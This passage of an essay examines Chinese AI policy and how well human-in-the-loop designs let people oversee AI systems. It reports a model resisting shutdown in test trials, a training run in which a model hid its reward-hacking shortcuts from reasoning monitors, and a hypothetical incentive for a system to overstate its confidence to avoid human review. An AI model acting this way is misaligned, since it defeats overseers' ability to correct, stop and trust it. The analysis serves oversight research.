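The 2017 Plan treats cooperation between people and machines mainly as a way to make AI more capable and the economy more productive. The State Council predicts that this cooperation will become "the mainstream method of production and service". The Plan deals with control of AI separately, through laws, ethical standards, safety assessments and rules on who is responsible for harm. It also calls for regulators to supervise both the design and the use of AI systems. Its technical boxes list a person in the loop as a research topic, not as a legal requirement.

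"Controllable" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the person using a system can correct it, that its developer can predict its behavior, or that the government can regulate both the user and the developer. These meanings can conflict. For example, a government may firmly control an AI company whose customers cannot challenge a decision.

The Plan called for ethical norms, which a government-appointed expert committee issued in September 2021. They are much more specific about people than the Plan is. They give people the right to decide whether to accept an AI service, and to stop interacting with it or halt the system's operation at any time. They also require that AI always remain under human control. These provisions go well beyond Pan's 2016 case for hybrids and Zheng's definition of a human-in-the-loop system. But such norms are weaker than laws, and a general right to halt a system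 does not specify who may halt one that serves millions.

Official concern has since widened to include AI that escapes control. Version 2.0 of the national AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, added a principle of trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. The framework, which offers guidance to developers and users, treats control as a safety issue and does not obviously draw on Pan's argument for combining different kinds of intelligence.

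The clearest later echo of the 2017 Plan is in the State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, which promotes the use of AI in almost every part of Chinese society until 2035. According to the English version in Geopolitechs' *China releases AI plus policy*, the new economy and society are to feature "human-machine collaboration, cross-boundary integration, and co-creation and sharing", which is nearly how the 2017 Plan describes the smart economy. The policy therefore draws on the Plan here, but on Pan at most indirectly, because the phrase concerns how people will work and live. The bilingual text lists "security and controllability" as a separate aim.

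China regulates AI largely through the companies that provide it. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, describes a system of algorithm registration, safety assessments and enforcement campaigns in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). It also reports that regulators published draft rules in January 2026 for AI services that imitate human companions. These are China's first systematic rules for such services, and they address the danger that users may become emotionally dependent on them, which Pan left out when he expressed hopes for closeness between people and machines.

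AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, are harder to fit into this system. The institute warns that their rapid spread makes it hard for developers to anticipate the risks they need to manage, and that some software for building agents does not check who is giving the commands. It also cites tests by the research group Palisade that bear directly on the right to halt an AI system. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 trials despite instructions to allow it.

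## What a person in the loop can and cannot oversee

Pan's 2016 article does not discuss who may correct or stop an AI system. He uses the phrase "man-in-the-loop" once, in a list of new forms of computing that also includes augmented reality. He mentions safety as something online crowd platforms should have, and safe driving as a problem AI could help with. He notes that deep-learning models are hard to explain and wants AI 2.0 to be explainable, which would help anyone who had to check a system's work. He comes closest to dividing authority when he says that AI may "make suggestions" about social problems, which leaves the decision to someone else, though he does not say whom.

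His later remarks follow the same pattern. In the 2017 editorial, he called for AI that is more robust and explainable, and in 2025 he warned about false statements, which concern the reliability of a model's output. He doesn't give his view of AI ethics or of how people should keep control in any of these texts or in the Chinese reports of his speeches. He may well have views on both, since he heads the government's advisory committee on AI, and most reports of his speeches are so short that they could have left them out.

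In their 2017 survey, Zheng and his co-authors describe people as the arbiters of value judgments and expect human-machine hybrids to help keep AI from getting out of control.

The claim that people should judge values is about authority, so it could hold even if machines became more accurate than people at everything. But a hybrid system may not refer value judgments to a person. Suppose a hospital's software predicts with 97 percent confidence that a patient will miss an appointment. Whether the hospital should give the slot to someone else is a question of fairness, and the confidence score has no bearing on it. Yet because the score is high, no person would see the case under the basic referral rule.

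The claim about control depends on what control means. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University, found no established Chinese definition of losing control of AI and derived one from the ordinary meaning of control. To control something, people must be able to assess it clearly and accurately and to correct its course. They can lose control because the system stops following rules or human wishes, or because they can no longer operate and manage it.

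By this standard, Zheng's referral loop lets people correct the machine only in the cases they see, and it leaves much of the assessment to the machine. The brain-inspired type can run without a person, so it may allow neither human correction nor human assessment. Its safety would then depend on human-like reasoning being safe, and people's intuitions are often wrong.

### Four roles for people

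People can oversee an AI system in at least four roles, which make different demands on them.

| Role | When the person acts | What the person needs | Does the basic referral loop supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering referred cases | When the machine's confidence is low | Knowledge of the subject | Yes |
| Approving actions beforehand | Before the system acts | A clear account of the action, and time to judge it | Only for referred cases |
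| Monitoring and stopping | While the system runs | A view of what it is doing, and a working way to halt it | No |
| Setting goals | Before the system starts, or when its purpose changes | Authority over what the system is for | No, designers do this outside the loop |

Doctors who judge the doubtful scans a system refers to them may be excellent at it and still not know how the system handled the other scans that day. Their role also gives them no power to switch it off. Designers can add the missing roles of monitoring the system and intervening. In shared driving, for example, the driver monitors the car and can take the wheel at any time.

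Psychologists at Zhejiang University, where Pan is a professor, treat hybrid intelligence and human control separately. In *Toward Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sort the methods of human-centered AI into five classes. They list hybrid-augmented intelligence as a broad strategy, alongside aligning AI with human values. They put human-in-the-loop design in another class, human controllability, which is meant to keep people in charge of critical decisions. In their framework for teams, people and AI share responsibility according to their strengths, but people supervise and have final control. Zheng's definition does not require human supervision or final control.

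### When the machine does not ask

The main objection to relying on the referral loop for safety is that the machine's own confidence score determines which cases people review, so they cannot correct errors in the rest. Ordinary mistakes are enough to cause this problem, as when AIhub's model confidently mislabeled unfamiliar cases.

Training can make the problem worse. Zheng's design aims to reduce human participation, and a developer might pursue this by penalizing the machine for every referral. Developers can encourage accurate confidence with the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a machine is right 70 percent of the time on a certain kind of case and states 0.7, its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it states 0.9 instead, its average penalty rises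 to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, so it gets a lower penalty by stating its confidence accurately.

Now suppose that the system refers every case with a score below 0.9, and that each referral adds 0.1 to the penalty. The penalty for stating 0.7 is then 0.31, while the penalty for stating 0.9 is still 0.25. Training would favor a machine that overstates its confidence and does not refer the case.

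Google observed a related effect in a model's written reasoning, the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer. People or monitoring software can read these steps for signs of trouble. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this text. A shortcut is a way to earn the reward without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes its tests but does not work. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

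According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts also became 61 percent less frequent during training, while solution features typical of shortcuts became 26 percent more common. If those features track the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2).

This was a small run outside any production model, so the percentages do not describe Gemini 4 Argon. The evidence about the cause is better than usual, however, because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning. The model need not have planned to deceive. Training favored text that did not mention shortcuts, and the model learned to stop mentioning them while still taking them.

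A reviewer who relied on the written reasoning would therefore have found fewer warning signs as the shortcuts became more common. A referral system that used the same text to decide which cases to send to a person would have had the same weakness.

### Referring cases by their stakes

Defenders of the loop can reply that a system should refer high-impact cases to a person however confident it is. This works well if a simple rule can identify those cases. A bank could require an employee's signature for every transfer above 100,000 yuan and enforce this in payment software that the AI system cannot change. An overconfident machine could not get such a transfer past the rule, and a deceptive one would have to mislead the employee to do so.

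The reply is weaker when it takes judgment to recognize a high-impact case. If the machine estimates the impact, it again determines when a person is consulted. Fixed rules can also miss harm that accumulates. For example, a thousand transfers of 900 yuan add up to 900,000 yuan without requiring a signature. The bank could lower the limit, but its employees would then have many more transfers to check and less time for each.

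Random checks can cover part of this gap. If reviewers examine 300 randomly chosen confident answers and find no mistakes, they can be about 95 percent sure that the error rate is below 1 percent. If the rate were 1 percent, the chance of finding no mistakes would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Rare faults are much harder to find this way. A fault that affects 1 in 10,000 answers has only a 3 percent chance of appearing in the sample, and the reviewers still have to recognize it.

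### Whether the pair does better than either alone

Even a perfect rule for choosing which cases people review helps only if their review improves the result, as Pan assumes when he claims that "1 + 1 > 2".

Experiments up to 2023 do not support this as a general claim. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. A hospital or company that only compared its staff with and without AI could therefore easily conclude that the partnership was working.

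The average combines tasks with very different results. When people were better than the machine, the pair outperformed the people by 0.46 standard deviations. When the machine was better, the pair did worse than the machine by 0.54 standard deviations. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the machine 73 percent and the pair 90 percent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the machine 73 percent and the pair 69 percent.

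A likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. If so, progress in AI will tend to weaken the case for hybrids, because the machine will outperform people at more and more tasks. However, in most of these experiments, people saw the machine's answer and made the final decision. Very few experiments divided the work in advance, as the referral loop does. The results are therefore stronger evidence against having a person review every case than against referring selected cases to a person.

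Large language models have not removed the difficulty. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5 percent, no better than a control group that could use any source. Users often left out important details and did not always pick the right suggestion from the several a model offered.

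That experiment used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were members of the public, so the results may not apply to doctors. But the experiment shows how much of a model's ability can be lost when people use it through conversation.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) report a more favorable result in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a study of 776 professionals developing product ideas at Procter & Gamble. Individuals with AI did about as well as two-person teams without it. This benefits the company, but the experiment did not test AI working alone, so it cannot show that a person and AI together do better than either would alone.

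### Automation bias

People who can reject a machine's answer often accept it when they should not, a tendency researchers call automation bias. It matters most when the person's role is to approve actions, where they start with the machine's proposal.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested how errors in ChatGPT's advice affect doctors' diagnoses. 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately added errors to the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3 percent on average, compared with 84.9 percent for those who received correct advice. All the doctors were free to ignore the advice and had completed at least 20 hours of training in using AI.

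The trial was small, and a good system would make far fewer mistakes than three in six. Those mistakes would do less damage overall, but each might be harder to catch, because a reviewer who has seen a hundred correct answers has little reason to expect the next to be wrong.

Better design can help people decide when to rely on a machine. Gao and colleagues found that drivers of automated cars adjusted their trust more appropriately when the car displayed what it detected and predicted. For single-pilot airliners, they propose sharing information and responsibility with a ground support station so that safety does not depend on one person's attention.

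They also acknowledge a lack of long-term data on whether people who work with AI lose their skills or come to depend on it. This matters for the referral loop because people who see only a few difficult cases may have had little recent practice with anything else.

### How users supervise AI agents

An AI agent can take hundreds of actions in one task, so approving each one soon becomes tiresome. Anthropic (2026) reports in *Claude Code auto mode* that users of its programming agent approve 93 percent of permission requests. This figure does not show whether they approve them carelessly, because a careful user would approve about as many if 93 percent of the requests were harmless.

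In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. As they gain experience, many people apparently move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stopping it when something looks wrong.

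This change can be sensible, because a user who watches the whole task may notice a problem that would not be obvious from any single request. But the user must keep watching and act before the harm is done. A company cannot recover a payment or a leaked customer file as easily as programmers can usually undo a bad change to their code.

Anthropic also found that on the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Much of the contact between users and agents is therefore referral by the agent. But the agent asks about what it finds unclear, so its questions cannot replace an independent check on actions it takes with confidence.

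### Wu Hequan's demand for human control

Wu Hequan, another member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, starts from a similar view of people and machines to Pan's. In China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026), he calls AI agents new partners for people. He thinks people are good at high-level decisions, emotional judgment and innovation, while agents are good at repetitive work, coordination and accurate execution.

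Unlike Pan, Wu does not treat this difference in abilities as sufficient. He warns that agents may absorb false information, exceed their authority or act without approval. Agents working together may also make conflicting decisions. Responsibility for a failure is hard to assign because the cause could be the model's training, the tools it used, its memory or a person's ambiguous instruction.

His first remedy is to set an agent's permissions according to the kind of task. An agent could answer simple queries freely but would face strict limits on anything involving money or private data. This is close to referring cases by their stakes, and it does not depend on the agent's confidence. He also wants records of everything an agent does, including its decisions, tool use and memory changes. Investigators could then examine cases that no person saw at the time, though Google's training run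 suggests that investigators should not rely on the agent's own account of its reasoning.

Wu would begin with simple, low-risk tasks and expand an agent's authority as people come to trust it. Human participation would therefore shrink over time, as it does in Zheng's design, though in Wu's scheme people decide when to give up a task, whereas in the referral loop a rising confidence score is enough. But good conduct on easy tasks, such as booking train tickets, is limited evidence that an agent can handle difficult ones, such as managing a pension fund.

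Finally, Wu suggests that users can have agents propose plans instead of carrying them out, and make the final decisions themselves. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping similarly called for AI to remain under human control at all times, Xinhua reported. Neither Wu nor Xi says what should happen when human control makes the results worse. The experiments suggest this is likely when the machine is better at the task than the person. Pan judges the partnership by how well it performs, so his standard would then favor giving the person a smaller part. Wu would still leave the decision to the person, who can be held responsible for it and may care about things the machine was not built to measure.

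Some risks also remain after a person approves a plan. An agent may follow a sensible plan badly, or meet a situation the plan did not cover. Someone then has to notice the problem and stop the agent, and Wu does not specify in his proposals who that should be.
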